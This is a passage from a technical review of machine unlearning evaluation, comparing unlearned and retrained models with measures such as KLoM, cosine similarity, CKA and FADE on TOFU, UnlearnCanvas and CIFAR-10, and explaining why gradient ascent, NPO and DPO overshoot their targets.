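FADE compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, but exact unlearning concerns whole distributions of models. Georgiev and colleagues designed KLoM (KL divergence of margins) to estimate the distance between such distributions for classifiers. A margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct label. A common version is log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of that label, so a margin of 0 means 50 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues proceed as follows:

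1. Train 100 models on all the data, then apply the unlearning method to each.
2. Train another 100 models on the retain set alone.
3. For one image, compute the margin under all 200 models.
4. Clip the margins to the range from −100 to 100 and sort each group of 100 into 20 bins.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the two histograms, with the retrained models' histogram first.
6. Repeat for other images from the forget, retain and validation sets.

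They report the average and the 95th percentile for each set, so poor results on a few images are visible even when the average is good. The unlearned models should also vary across seeds as the retrained models do. If the retrained models' margins for an image range from −1 to 3, a single unlearned model with a margin of 1 fits within that range. A hundred unlearned models that all have a margin of exactly 1 would not match the retrained models' spread, although the comparison would show this only if the bins were fine enough.

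KLoM also detects a failure that membership inference can miss. A classifier that guesses at random treats forgotten and unseen images alike, so an attacker cannot tell them apart. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent with too high a learning rate could reduce a strong attack's success to almost exactly chance, but validation accuracy dropped by 20 per cent. KLoM detects this damage because it compares the classifier with retrained models, which do not guess at random. On this measure, several standard unlearning methods for image classifiers often did worse overall than the unchanged original model.

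The divergence would be infinite if a bin contained retrained models but no unlearned ones, so Georgiev and colleagues give empty bins a probability of 0.00001, which caps the score at around 12. A few extreme images therefore cannot dominate the average as they can with FADE, but KLoM cannot separate bad results from worse ones once they reach the cap. The bins may also be coarse. If they divide the range evenly, each is 10 units wide, so margins of 1 and 9 fall in the same bin even though they correspond to probabilities of 73 and 99.99 per cent.

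The margin also covers only the correct label, so two classifiers could give a cat photograph the same margin while one mistakes it for a dog and the other for a lorry. KLoM needs 200 training runs for each forget set, which is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

### Internal representations

A classifier's last hidden layer turns each record into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the output layer uses to make a prediction. *Erased, but Not Gone* proves that two models can make identical predictions from different representations. The proof uses an output layer that is unaffected by shifts in some direction, so moving every forget-set record's representation a fixed amount in that direction leaves all predictions the same. Someone who sees only predictions cannot detect the difference, but someone who has the weights can, and so can a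 company that reuses the representations in another product.

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) compare representations record by record using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training from different seeds can produce rotated versions of much the same representation, which cosine similarity would count as different, so they train the original and retrained models from the same seed. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.993, compared with 0.431 for retrained models with different seeds.

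Their M3 measure directly tests whether unlearning moved the forget set towards the retrained model:

M3 = average over F of [similarity(unlearned, retrained) − similarity(original, retrained)].

A positive value means the model moved towards the retrained model, and a negative value means it moved away. Cosma and Finke trained small networks on ten tabular datasets, such as income and medical records, and removed a random 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the records. They tested gradient ascent, NegGrad+ (a weighted form of gradient difference), further training on the retain set alone, and SCRUB. SCRUB trains a copy of the original model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set.

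M3 was negative for all four methods over the ten datasets combined, so unlearning moved the forget records' representations away from the retrained model's. With 5 per cent of the records removed, M3 was negative for every method in eight of the ten datasets. The exceptions, Heart Disease and German Credit, had forget sets of only 12 and 40 records.

The sign is clear, but it is weaker evidence against unlearning than it seems. The original model's average similarity to the retrained one was already 0.993, so unlearning could raise it by only about 0.007 but could lower it much more. Retraining without a few random records had barely changed the representations, so almost any disturbance would count as movement away from the retrained model. Cosma and Finke also plot M3 without testing its significance.

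Their main measure, M2, is the average similarity between the unlearned and retrained models on forget records minus the median similarity on retain records. It should be zero if unlearning has placed the forget records as accurately as the rest. All four methods passed the output tests on average, with membership attacks within 0.05 of chance and accuracy largely preserved. Yet M2 was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in all but two, gradient ascent on the 1 and 5 per cent forget sets.

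These gaps are tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047, and they depend on the method of calculation. A few badly aligned records pull down a mean but hardly affect a median, so M2 could be negative even if forget and retain records had the same distribution of similarities. When Cosma and Finke used the retain set's mean instead, five of the 12 gaps changed sign and only three remained significant. They checked that M2 centres on zero for pairs of retrained models, but those pairs had different seeds and therefore much lower similarities. With mini-batch training, the normal practice for neural networks, M2 turned positive for three of the four methods. Despite the 10 significant results, M2 is weak evidence that unlearning left traces.

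Another of their measures, M4, needs no retrained model. For each forget record, it finds the most similar retain record, then ranks that similarity against the same figure computed for retain records. Cosma and Finke expect a rank of 0.50 after successful unlearning. They tested this on photographs of faces, removing every picture of certain people. With the smallest forget set, M4 was 0.94 before unlearning, 0.91 after gradient ascent and 0.24 after SCRUB. They interpret the SCRUB result as overshoot. But a retained picture can match other pictures of the same person, while a removed picture cannot, because the retain set contains none of that person. The correct value may therefore be well below 0.50, and determining it would require a retrained model.

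### Direction and distance

*Erased, but Not Gone* compares models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not require shared seeds. If the rows of a matrix X are one model's representations of a set of examples, XXᵀ is a table of the similarities between every pair of examples. CKA is the cosine similarity between two models' tables. Rotating a model's representations by a matrix Q does not change CKA, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ.

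The main experiment removed a whole class from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and compared seven unlearning methods with ten retrained models. The study also measured how closely unlearning and retraining matched in the direction they shifted the representations. It averaged each model's representations of a set of images, then took the cosine between the two shifts from the original model. The last column of the table gives the forget-set accuracy of a "linear probe", a new output layer trained on the frozen representations with all the original labels.

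| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | CKA, forget set | Direction, forget set | Direction, retain set | Probe accuracy, forget set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 0.580 | – | – | 98.2 |
| Another retrained model | 0.0 | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.543 | 45.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 0.517 | 0.925 | −0.280 | 46.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6 | 0.443 | 0.884 | −0.281 | 49.4 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 0.017 | 0.703 | 0.144 | 54.2 |
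| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 0.087 | 0.767 | 0.278 | 74.7 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 0.603 | 0.884 | −0.336 | 70.2 |
| POUR-P | 0.0 | 0.627 | 0.816 | 0.401 | 83.4 |
| POUR-D | 0.0 | 0.630 | 0.849 | 0.064 | 70.2 |

On the forget set, four of the seven methods made the classifier less similar to the retrained models. One of them, Amnesiac, had perfect forget accuracy and kept 97.9 per cent accuracy on the retain set, but its CKA with the retrained models fell from 0.580 to 0.087.

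All seven methods moved the forget images in roughly the same direction as retraining did. Three moved the retain images in a partly opposite direction, and POUR-D's shift on those images was almost unrelated to retraining's. Retain scores should also be compared with the seed baseline, because an additional retrained model reached only 0.543, where 1 is a perfect score. POUR-P's 0.401 is just below the range of 0.44 to 0.65 for pairs of retrained models, and the study classes that result as inconclusive.

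Unlearning can shift a model in the right direction but so far that it ends up no closer to the retrained model. Suppose retraining shifts the average representation by 1 unit and unlearning shifts it by m units, where c is the cosine between the two shifts. The remaining distance is √(1 + m² − 2mc), compared with 1 before unlearning. In a comparison with a single retrained model, Amnesiac moved the forget-set average in broadly the right direction (c = 0.795) but too far (m = 1.612), leaving it at a distance of 1.02, slightly further away than before unlearning.

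SCRUB did much better on the forget set, where the remaining distance was 0.35. But on the retain set it had m = 4.578 and c = −0.345, so its average ended five times as far from the retrained model's as the original model's was. Part of that may be noise, since retrained models agree only moderately on how the retain images should shift. SCRUB's accuracy on those images was 99.0 per cent, slightly higher than the retrained model's, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change.

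The probe measures how easily someone could recover the forgotten class from the representations, and it ranks the methods very differently from CKA. SCRUB's probe result is almost identical to the retrained model's, although its CKA is worse than the original model's. POUR-P has one of the best CKA values, but its forgotten class is the easiest to recover. When the experimenters trained the models again on five forgotten images, SSD regained 90 per cent accuracy on the class after 25 to 35 passes, while the retrained models that reached that level took 44 to 48. Amnesiac never recovered, despite its very low CKA. A large distance from the retrained model's representations can therefore mean that a method has scrambled the information about the class, and a method at a small distance may still retain that information.

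## Benchmark results where scores improve and distance grows

The most direct evidence comes from measuring both the usual scores and the distance from the retrained model for the same models. Cho and colleagues measured both for a language model on TOFU and an image generator on UnlearnCanvas. In both cases, unlearning improved the scores and often increased the distance, though the language results support this for fewer methods than the image results do.

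### A language model on TOFU

Cho and colleagues finetuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all of TOFU for five epochs, or passes over the data. They then used five methods to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the dataset's fictitious authors: GA, GD, DPO, NPO and inverted hinge loss (IHL). IHL lowers the probability of the correct next token and raises that of the most likely alternative. Three of the paper's six authors had helped to propose IHL, so their criticism covers their own method.

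Unlearning also took five epochs and used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank sets the size of these matrices. The main results use rank 32, and the researchers also tried ranks 4, 8 and 16. They ran three random seeds and measured FADE, their estimate of the two-way KL divergence, on the forget-set questions.

None of the five methods brought the distance down to the seed baseline. With GA and GD the distance grew as unlearning went on, and with NPO and DPO it often levelled off far from the baseline. Yet forget quality improved considerably for the 1 per cent forget set, and for the 10 per cent set IHL came close to the best possible score while preserving the model's general usefulness.

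The paper plots the TOFU distances and describes them as rising only for GA and GD. In their introduction, Cho and colleagues say that existing methods leave models further from the retrained one than before unlearning, which is broader than this description supports for language models. For NPO and DPO, it is safer to conclude that they stopped well short of the target, because a distance that levels off far from the baseline could still be smaller than the original model's.

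### The profession of an author's father

The earlier question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father illustrates these distances. Cho and colleagues took one retrained model's ten most likely answers and calculated the negative log-likelihood of each under all three retrained models and the five unlearned ones. The table gives the range over the ten answers and an answer that each unlearned model produced.

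| Model | Negative log-likelihood of the ten answers (nats) | An answer from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| First retrained model | 1.2 to 4.1 | "a professional videographer" |
| Second retrained model | 0.9 to 7.2 | – |
| Third retrained model | 1.7 to 10.6 | – |
| DPO | 13.8 to 24.8 | "My understanding doesn't cover that subject." |
| NPO | 23.6 to 30.2 | A passage about the role of a hairdresser |
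| IHL | 156 to 209 | "the", repeated |
| GD | 1,320 to 1,704 | "and", repeated |
| GA | 1,608 to 2,112 | "narratives", repeated |

DPO comes closest to the retrained models, but even the likeliest of the ten answers has a probability of only about one in a million under DPO. The retrained models would also almost never produce the unlearned models' outputs. The first retrained model assigns a negative log-likelihood of 72 to DPO's refusal and more than 400 to NPO's passages, although those passages are much longer.

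The table has no column for the original model. That model had memorised a different answer and might also have given these ten guesses very low probabilities, so the table does not show that unlearning increased the distance.

The figures for the collapsed models are also inconsistent. GA produced the same output, "narratives" repeated, in all 100 trials, so that output should have a negative log-likelihood close to 0. Cho and colleagues report 100.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. Either they did not use the plain sampling they describe, or the likelihoods are inaccurate. The very large distances for GA and GD are therefore best read as signs of collapse rather than as precise measurements.

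A rough check that avoids these likelihoods still agrees with the reported direction for GA. For another question, about the full name of an author born in Taipei, the recorded answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa." The retrained model gives that sentence a negative log-likelihood of 47.8. If the original model always gave this answer, KL(p‖r), the half of the distance that averages over the model's own answers, would be 47.8 nats. GA answers with "narratives" repeated, which has a negative log-likelihood of 101.0 under the retrained model. If GA always gave that answer, KL(p‖r) would be 101.0 nats, about twice as large. This is only one question, and the 101.0 figure depends on how long GA repeats the word.

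The gap between unlearned and retrained models is also less clear for long answers. Cho and colleagues asked the models about another fictitious author, Moshe Ben-David, and how his parents' professions had influenced his writing. The first retrained model gave its ten most likely answers negative log-likelihoods of about 12 to 16. For the same answers, the other two retrained models gave values of about 18 to 41, and the DPO model gave values of about 29 to 65. These ranges overlap, so on some long answers the DPO model may differ from a retrained model no more than a model retrained with another random seed does. A comparison with the seed baseline therefore needs many questions.

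### Forgetting too much and too little

IHL had nearly optimal forget quality on the 10 per cent forget set, but in every example that Cho and colleagues print from after five epochs, the model answers by repeating the word "the". This resembles the earlier example with five possible outputs, in which a model had the right truth ratio but almost always produced gibberish.

DPO has a different problem. It refuses some questions but still reveals the facts when answering others. When the DPO model was asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, its most likely answer was "The author's name is Hina Ameen", which is correct. It gave this sentence a probability of about 8 per cent and another sentence with the same name about 3 per cent. The retrained model gave the first sentence a probability of about five in a trillion.

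DPO had therefore suppressed the retrained model's plausible guesses too much and the true answer too little, and an average forgetting score could hide both errors. Stronger unlearning might reduce the remaining 8 per cent, but would not by itself restore the guesses about videographers and dermatologists.

Cho and colleagues tried several LoRA ranks, but they used one learning rate, 10⁻⁴, for all five unlearning methods. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, so the results don't rule out that GA or GD would have come closer to the retrained model with smaller updates or an earlier stop.

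### Artistic styles on UnlearnCanvas

For images, Cho and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used generator, on all of UnlearnCanvas. They removed the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh in separate runs, using four methods (EDiff, ESD, SalUn and SHS) with their default settings. The table gives FADE and unlearn accuracy (UA), which comes from the style classifier. The FADE values for the retrained model are the seed baselines.

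| Model | Monet UA (%) | Monet FADE | Picasso UA (%) | Picasso FADE | Van Gogh UA (%) | Van Gogh FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 84.4 | 0 | 86.0 | 0 | 108.2 |
| Retrained | 100 | 0.27 | 99 | 1.03 | 99 | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 99 | 334.7 | 100 | 341.5 | 98 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100 | 180.9 | 100 | 176.3 | 100 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 74 | 214.6 | 89 | 213.3 | 26 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 77 | 171.6 | 97 | 186.2 | 88 | 149.2 |

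Unlearn accuracy rose and the distance grew in all twelve runs. The distance grew least for SHS on Van Gogh, from 108.2 to 149.2. It grew most for EDiff on Picasso, where it became about four times as large while unlearn accuracy reached 100 per cent. The distance doubled even for SalUn on Van Gogh, where the classifier still recognised Van Gogh in 74 per cent of the pictures.

ESD and EDiff are designed to make the generator ignore the style in the prompt, whereas the retrained models draw in a consistent but wrong style. Cho and colleagues therefore consider the larger distances unsurprising. They add that the plain pictures from ESD and EDiff could reveal the unlearning, since someone could notice that the generator produces them only when asked for Van Gogh.

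FADE on the forgotten style does not measure damage to everything else. SHS ended closest to the retrained model on Monet and Van Gogh but damaged the generator the most. After SHS removed Monet, the classifier recognised the other styles only 45 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent. The generator's FID, a standard measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose from 49.0 to 109.3. A user would probably prefer ESD's generator, which had a slightly larger FADE but 75 per cent accuracy on other styles and an FID of 63.0.

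### The image reference

The retrained generators were an imperfect reference for the unlearned ones, because Cho and colleagues left all three artists out of the retrained generators' finetuning data, whereas each unlearning run removed only one. A generator that had unlearned Monet should still have been influenced by the Picasso and Van Gogh pictures, but its reference was not finetuned on them. This might explain why the retrained generators recognisably drew only 93 per cent of the other styles, against 98 per cent for the original. If the test covered the 49 remaining styles, the two missing artists would account for about four points of the five-point gap.

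The mismatch affects the distance both before and after unlearning, so it cannot easily explain an increase of 255 for EDiff on Picasso. It could more easily explain the increase of 41 for SHS on Van Gogh. The seed baseline doesn't measure the mismatch's effect, because the retrained generators all lacked the same three artists.

Another limit is that Stable Diffusion had probably seen work by all three painters during pretraining. Cho and colleagues call their retrained generators unknowledgeable about the target styles, but those generators lacked only the UnlearnCanvas version of each style. The experiment properly uses the retraining standard to measure whether a method removes the influence of the finetuning pictures. It is weaker evidence of whether a method makes the generator forget Monet altogether. A method that did so would also remove what the generator learned about Monet in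 pretraining, which could move it away from a reference that keeps that knowledge.

In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) used a better-matched reference. For each artist, they finetuned a new Stable Diffusion v1.5 on all of UnlearnCanvas except that artist's pictures. They then averaged FADE over the same three artists. For the methods that both studies tested, the next table compares the *TILDE* figures with averages calculated from Cho and colleagues' results.

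| Method | Average FADE, reference without all three artists | Average FADE, reference without only the removed artist |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | Not reported |
| SHS | 169 | 150 |
| ESD | 189 | 200 and 254 (two versions) |
| EDiff | 335 | 287 |

The distances are similar in size, which suggests that the extra missing artists did not cause most of Cho and colleagues' result. But George and colleagues give no figure for the original model, so they cannot show that the distance grew. Their own method, TILDE, aims to suppress the unwanted concept while keeping the output distribution as close as possible to the original model's. Its average distance was 130, the lowest of the eleven methods they tested. That is larger than the average of 93 for Cho and colleagues' original generators, but the comparison is uncertain because the two set-ups differ.

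Their results also show that a method can have a low FADE and still badly damage the pictures. SHS had the third-lowest FADE, but its FID was 171.3, against 9.6 for TILDE. Another method, MACE, had a very high FADE of 67,370. It removed the target styles from every picture but left the generator almost unable to draw anything else.

George and colleagues also question the classifier behind unlearn accuracy. They observed that UnlearnCanvas's "Van Gogh" pictures differ from his actual paintings in colour, brushwork and composition, and that the classifier often fails to recognise the historical style. They instead asked a vision-language model whether each picture showed the style. EDiff removed Monet's style from only 18 per cent of pictures by this test, and the two versions of ESD removed it from 17 and 41 per cent. Cho and colleagues' classifier had given scores of 99 and 100 per cent.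 The studies also used different prompts, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the classifier, but it suggests that some perfect scores would be much lower with another judge.

### Other models and other distances

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* is the closest independent parallel, although it does not use FADE. The study applied six methods, including GA, gradient difference and NPO, at three learning rates to produce 234 unlearned models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. In 170 of them, accuracy on the retain set stayed at 70 per cent or more.

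Of those 170 models, 132 (78 per cent) moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain sets. But 159 (94 per cent) moved further away in their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a question. Most models therefore moved closer in accuracy while moving further away in activations.

The second result needs the same caution as Cosma and Finke's M3. The original and retrained models probably began with very similar activations, because they came from the same pretrained model, used the same seed, and were finetuned by training a number of parameters equal to only about 0.1 per cent of the model's total. The study had only one retrained model for each combination of model and benchmark, so it has no seed baseline for judging how much of the change matters.

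Its comparison of output distributions is closer to Cho and colleagues' question. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but has an upper limit. In all five combinations of model and benchmark, models with lower forget accuracy tended to have outputs further from the retrained model's, with rank correlations between −0.44 and −0.80. The correlation's sign was uncertain only in the combination with the fewest models. These correlations compare unlearned models with one another, so they do not show how many ended up further from the retrained model than the original model was.

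At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁵, most methods barely changed the original model, and its forget accuracy stayed above the retrained model's. At 10⁻⁴, five of the six methods reduced forget accuracy far below the retrained model's and damaged retain accuracy too. On one benchmark, training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy of any method, but its forget and retain accuracies differed from the retrained model's by a total of 149 percentage points. Across the six methods at that rate, the lower a method's forget accuracy was, the further its two accuracies were from the retrained model's.

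### A partly contrary result

A method can come much closer to the retrained model on TOFU if it has an estimate of where that model would be. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) proposes SHIFT, which constructs such an estimate without retraining. SHIFT moves a copy of the model's weights halfway back to their pre-finetuning values, then briefly trains the copy on the retain set. This should restore the retained knowledge but not what the model learned only from the forget set. SHIFT then extrapolates the resulting changes in the copy's predictions, trains the actual model towards the extrapolated predictions, and repeats.

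Luong and Chen compared SHIFT with eleven other methods on three Llama models, including the 8-billion-parameter model that Cho and colleagues used. They measured distance as the average gap from the retrained model in four forget-set scores: a combined memorization score, the truth ratio, extraction strength and ROUGE-L. SHIFT's average gap was 0.019, compared with 0.071 for NPO, the next best, and 0.202 for GA.

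NPO also looks better in Luong and Chen's experiments than in Cho and colleagues'. Luong and Chen's aggregate score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, averaged 0.068 for the original models, 0.561 after NPO and 0.637 for the retrained models, so NPO moved the score most of the way to that of the retrained models. But Luong and Chen's main runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of Cho and colleagues', and their distance measure compares a few scores rather than full output distributions.

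This is good evidence that unlearning need not move a model away from the retrained one on every measure. It does not establish that SHIFT would have a low FADE, because a model could match all four scores and still replace the retrained model's plausible guesses with different ones. SHIFT's forget quality averaged −2.07 on Cho and colleagues' logarithmic scale, still below −1.3, the conventional threshold for rejecting a match. Luong and Chen also ran each method in the main comparison with only one seed.

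SHIFT was less successful on MUSE's news articles. The score for knowledge of the forgotten articles was 0.644 for the original model, 0.328 for the retrained model and 0.572 after SHIFT, so most of the excess knowledge remained. Gradient difference lowered this score to 0.340, very close to the retrained model's, but it reduced the score for knowledge of the retained articles from 0.555 to 0.121, while SHIFT kept that score at 0.539. SHIFT also needs a copy of the weights from before the model saw the forget set, and that copy may not exist if the data was part of pretraining.

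Luong and Chen's other experiments also show scores improving as models move past the retrained one. They measured privacy leakage with a score based on membership inference, which is close to −100 before unlearning and 0 for the retrained model. A positive value means that the forget set looks less familiar to the model than data it was not trained on. When they raised the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ on a 1-billion-parameter model, NPO's leakage went from −100 to +52. A weighted form of gradient ascent called WGA reached an aggregate score of 0.692, above the retrained model's 0.641, with a leakage of +54.

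The same thing happened to NPO on the 8-billion-parameter model with the 5 per cent forget set. Its aggregate score of 0.666 was the highest of the twelve methods and higher than the retrained model's 0.641, but its leakage was +44. A developer who chose the method or learning rate by aggregate score would have selected a model that had gone past the target.

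## Why ascent and preference losses overshoot

The simplest explanation for overshoot is that the loss gives the model a direction to move in but no stopping point. Gradient ascent keeps lowering an answer's probability after it has reached the retrained model's level, and NPO slows down at a rate that depends on the original model rather than the retrained one. The idea comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used it to explain why gradient ascent collapses.

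### The push under gradient ascent

A classifier computes a score z_k for each possible output k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j). If y is the correct output, the derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to z_y, and −p_k with respect to the score z_k of any other output. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the correct output's score in proportion to 1 − p_y. This factor grows from 0.05 when the correct output has a probability of 95 per cent to 0.40 at 60 per cent and 0.99 at 1 per cent, and it approaches 1 as the probability falls further.

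Ordinary training pushes the answer's score up, and the push fades as the model learns the answer. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of this push, so it is weakest at the start of unlearning, grows as the answer becomes less likely, and is nearly constant once the answer is already unlikely. Zhang and colleagues show this for a linear classifier and conclude that gradient ascent may at first bring the model closer to the retrained one, but "would ultimately send the model to infinity".

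The earlier cat photograph illustrates this. Its correct label had a probability of 95 per cent before unlearning and 60 per cent after retraining. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has one adjustable number for this photograph, the log-odds of the correct label, and each step of gradient ascent lowers it by 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of that label. The table shows roughly how many steps gradient ascent and two versions of NPO take to reach various probabilities.

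| Probability of the correct label | Two-way KL from retrained model (nats) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (original model) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% (retrained model) | 0 | 200 | 200 | 210 |
| 16% | 0.9 | 235 | 240 | 275 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 265 | 275 | 765 |
| One in a million | 8.5 | 360 | 440 | 4.75 million |

Gradient ascent takes about 200 steps to bring the model to the retrained model's probability. After another 35 steps, the model is as far from the retrained model as it was before unlearning, and 30 steps later it is more than three times as far. Forget loss rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the model starts moving away from the retrained model.

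Language models behave similarly at each token. Wang and colleagues write the gradient as 1/p times the gradient of p, where p is the token's probability. They attribute excessive unlearning mainly to the factor 1/p, because it grows as the token becomes less likely. But the softmax contributes a factor of p that cancels it, so the push on the token's score is again 1 − p, which levels off at 1 as p approaches 0.

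They also measured how much each gradient step on the forget set would damage other data, using the 5 per cent forget set of TOFU and Llama-2-7B. In a run of about 60 steps, the damage was concentrated between steps 20 and 40 and followed much the same course as the forgetting. One would expect this slow start and rapid fall if the push strengthens as answers become less likely, and the speed of the fall leaves little time to stop training.

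### How NPO slows down

The NPO loss for one answer is (2/β) · log(1 + (p/q)^β), where p is now the answer's current probability and q is its probability under the original model. Differentiating with respect to log p gives the weight

W = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β).

NPO multiplies gradient ascent's gradient by W. At the start p equals q, so W is 1 and the two methods take the same first step. As the answer becomes less likely, W falls towards zero.

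How quickly W falls depends on β. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of news articles and books, set β to 0.1. Suppose an answer has become e⁻²⁰ times as likely as before, or about two billionths. Then (p/q)^β is e⁻², or 0.135, and W is 0.24. NPO still pushes about a quarter as hard as gradient ascent on an answer that the model would practically never give. For an answer of 20 tokens, though, this drop averages only 1 nat per token.

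The weight W depends on p and q but not on the retrained model's probability, so it has no particular value when the answer reaches its target. In the cat example, W at the target is still 0.98 with β = 0.1 and 0.77 with β = 1. The larger β makes the later stages much slower, but the model still takes only 65 steps to go from the target to a point as far from it as where it started.

No single β can solve this for every answer, because different answers need different drops in log-probability. In the earlier example with five outputs, retraining lowered the true answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.04, a drop of 2.9 nats. The retrained model in Cho and colleagues' experiment gave the sentence with Hsiao Yun-Hwa's full name a negative log-likelihood of 47.8. If the original model had memorised that sentence almost perfectly, the correct drop was nearly 48 nats. With β = 0.5, the setting that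 Wang and colleagues chose for NPO, W is still 0.39 when the first answer reaches its target, so the loss would overshoot. For the second answer, W would fall below one in a billion before the answer reached its target, so training would practically stop short.

DPO has the same limitation. Its weight on the true answer is 1/(1 + e^(βg)), where g is the increase, in nats, in the refusal's log-probability relative to the true answer's since unlearning began. If β is 0.1 and g is 20, the weight is 0.12. The weight shrinks as the model comes to prefer the refusal more strongly, whether or not a retrained model would ever refuse.

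### How fast the methods drift

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent drifts much faster than NPO in a simple case. They consider logistic regression with no more forget-set examples than input features, where the examples' inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. They measure drift by how much the model's scores on the forget set have changed since the start. With n forget-set examples, step size η and t steps, the drift is roughly proportional to

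- η · t / √n for gradient ascent, and
- √n · log(1 + c · η · t / n) for NPO, where c is a constant.

Doubling the number of steps doubles the drift under gradient ascent but eventually adds only a fixed amount under NPO. This is a good explanation of why NPO takes longer to collapse. However, NPO's logarithmic drift still has no limit, and the theorem measures distance from the original model, so it does not show that NPO stops near the retrained one.

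Their synthetic experiment does measure distance from a retrained model. They trained a small classifier on 200 forget-set examples and 1,000 retain-set examples. The labels were mostly 1 in the forget set and mostly 0 in the retain set. They plotted KL(r‖p), where r is the retrained model, on each set over 2,000 steps of unlearning. When the two sets came from different regions of the input space, the original model started at a distance of 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set.

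Within 1,200 steps, all the methods, including plain gradient ascent, came within 0.005 of the retrained model on the forget set, except one that trained the model to guess forget-set labels at random. But on the retain set, the distance kept growing under gradient ascent, even with the retain-set loss added. Under NPO and DPO with that loss, it grew slowly and then levelled off. So an ascent method can pass very close to the retrained model on the forget set while moving away from it elsewhere. The setup favoured all these methods, because the experimenters picked each one's learning rate by grid search and the model had only 128 trainable weights.

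On TOFU, the same researchers found that gradient ascent's forget quality peaked and then fell steeply. With the 1 per cent forget set, the peak came at the sixth gradient step. With the larger forget sets, forget quality never reached 0.05, the level they count as meaningful forgetting. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau and stayed there, which is a practical advantage. In their main comparison, they plotted each method at the epoch with its best forget quality, but a developer could not identify that epoch without the retrained model.

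### Missing targets

Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. The correct loss for each forget-set example is the loss it would have under a retrained model, which nobody knows without retraining. Examples also reach their correct losses at different times, so there may be no stopping point that is right for all of them.

The original classifier gives each of three photographs a 95 per cent probability of its recorded label. A retrained model would still give the first 94 per cent, because the retain set contains many near-copies of it. The second is the cat for which the retrained model gives 60 per cent, and the third is the cat mislabelled "chair", for which it gives "chair" 1 per cent. In the simple model above, gradient ascent should stop after about 35 steps for the first, 200 for the second and 265 for the third. If it stops at step 200 for all three, the first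 photograph ends 34 points below its target, having started only 1 point above it.

Knowing the correct average would not help much. A method could match the three targets' average of 52 per cent by setting every photograph's probability to 52 per cent. The individual probabilities would then be wrong by 42, 8 and 51 percentage points.

Georgiev and colleagues observed this with SCRUB on CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a normal distribution to the retrained models' outputs and tracked how well the unlearned models' average output matched it. For many forget-set images, the match improved and then worsened as unlearning continued, at different times for different images. They also point out that a retrained model's loss may rise on retain-set images that resemble the forget set, because the model has lost useful examples.

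Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) identified the problem in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* by running membership attacks tailored to each example. Several unlearning methods made some forget-set examples harder to identify as training data and others easier. With two leading methods, more than half of the retained training examples also became easier to identify. A simple method for choosing a separate stopping point for each example did not improve privacy.

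A model's loss on the data to be deleted can be very close to the retrained model's before unlearning begins. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026), the original model's loss on that data was already 0.932 times the retrained model's, so a rise of about 7 per cent would have matched it. Thirty steps of gradient ascent raised the loss to 3.081 times the retrained model's and increased the error on test data by 8.3 per cent.

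*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) gives a similar example for forecasting. On a measure of how well forecasts correlate with outcomes, the original model scored 0.55 for 2020, and a model retrained without that year's data still scored 0.51. The TS-Unlearn method trains the model's predictions for the deleted year towards random noise. This moved the model away from the retrained one and worsened its forecasts on test data.

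### CIFAR-10 runs that did nothing or broke the model

Even if the target is missing, a good choice of learning rate and training time might land near it. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) tested this by reporting every setting tried, not only the best. It used KLoM, which compares the margins of 100 unlearned classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones, and took the 95th percentile over the images in each set.

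The experiments tested gradient ascent in 35 settings, combining seven learning rates with five training times. They also tested 48 settings of a second method, which follows ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The nine forget sets each had 10, 100 or 500 images. Three were random, and the other six contained images that lie along the main patterns in how training images influence one another's predictions.

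Most runs either stayed close to the original model or badly damaged it. The results differed a lot between forget sets:

- On a set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- On a random set, some gradient ascent runs came closer to the retrained models on the forget set but became much worse on other images.
- On a set drawn from the second main pattern, some runs of the combined method improved without breaking the model. They used about 25 per cent of the computation of retraining to remove 0.2 per cent of the data.

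The share of failed runs depends partly on the hyperparameter grid, since a learning rate of 0.00001 would probably do very little. It is stronger evidence that no run succeeded on the influential images.

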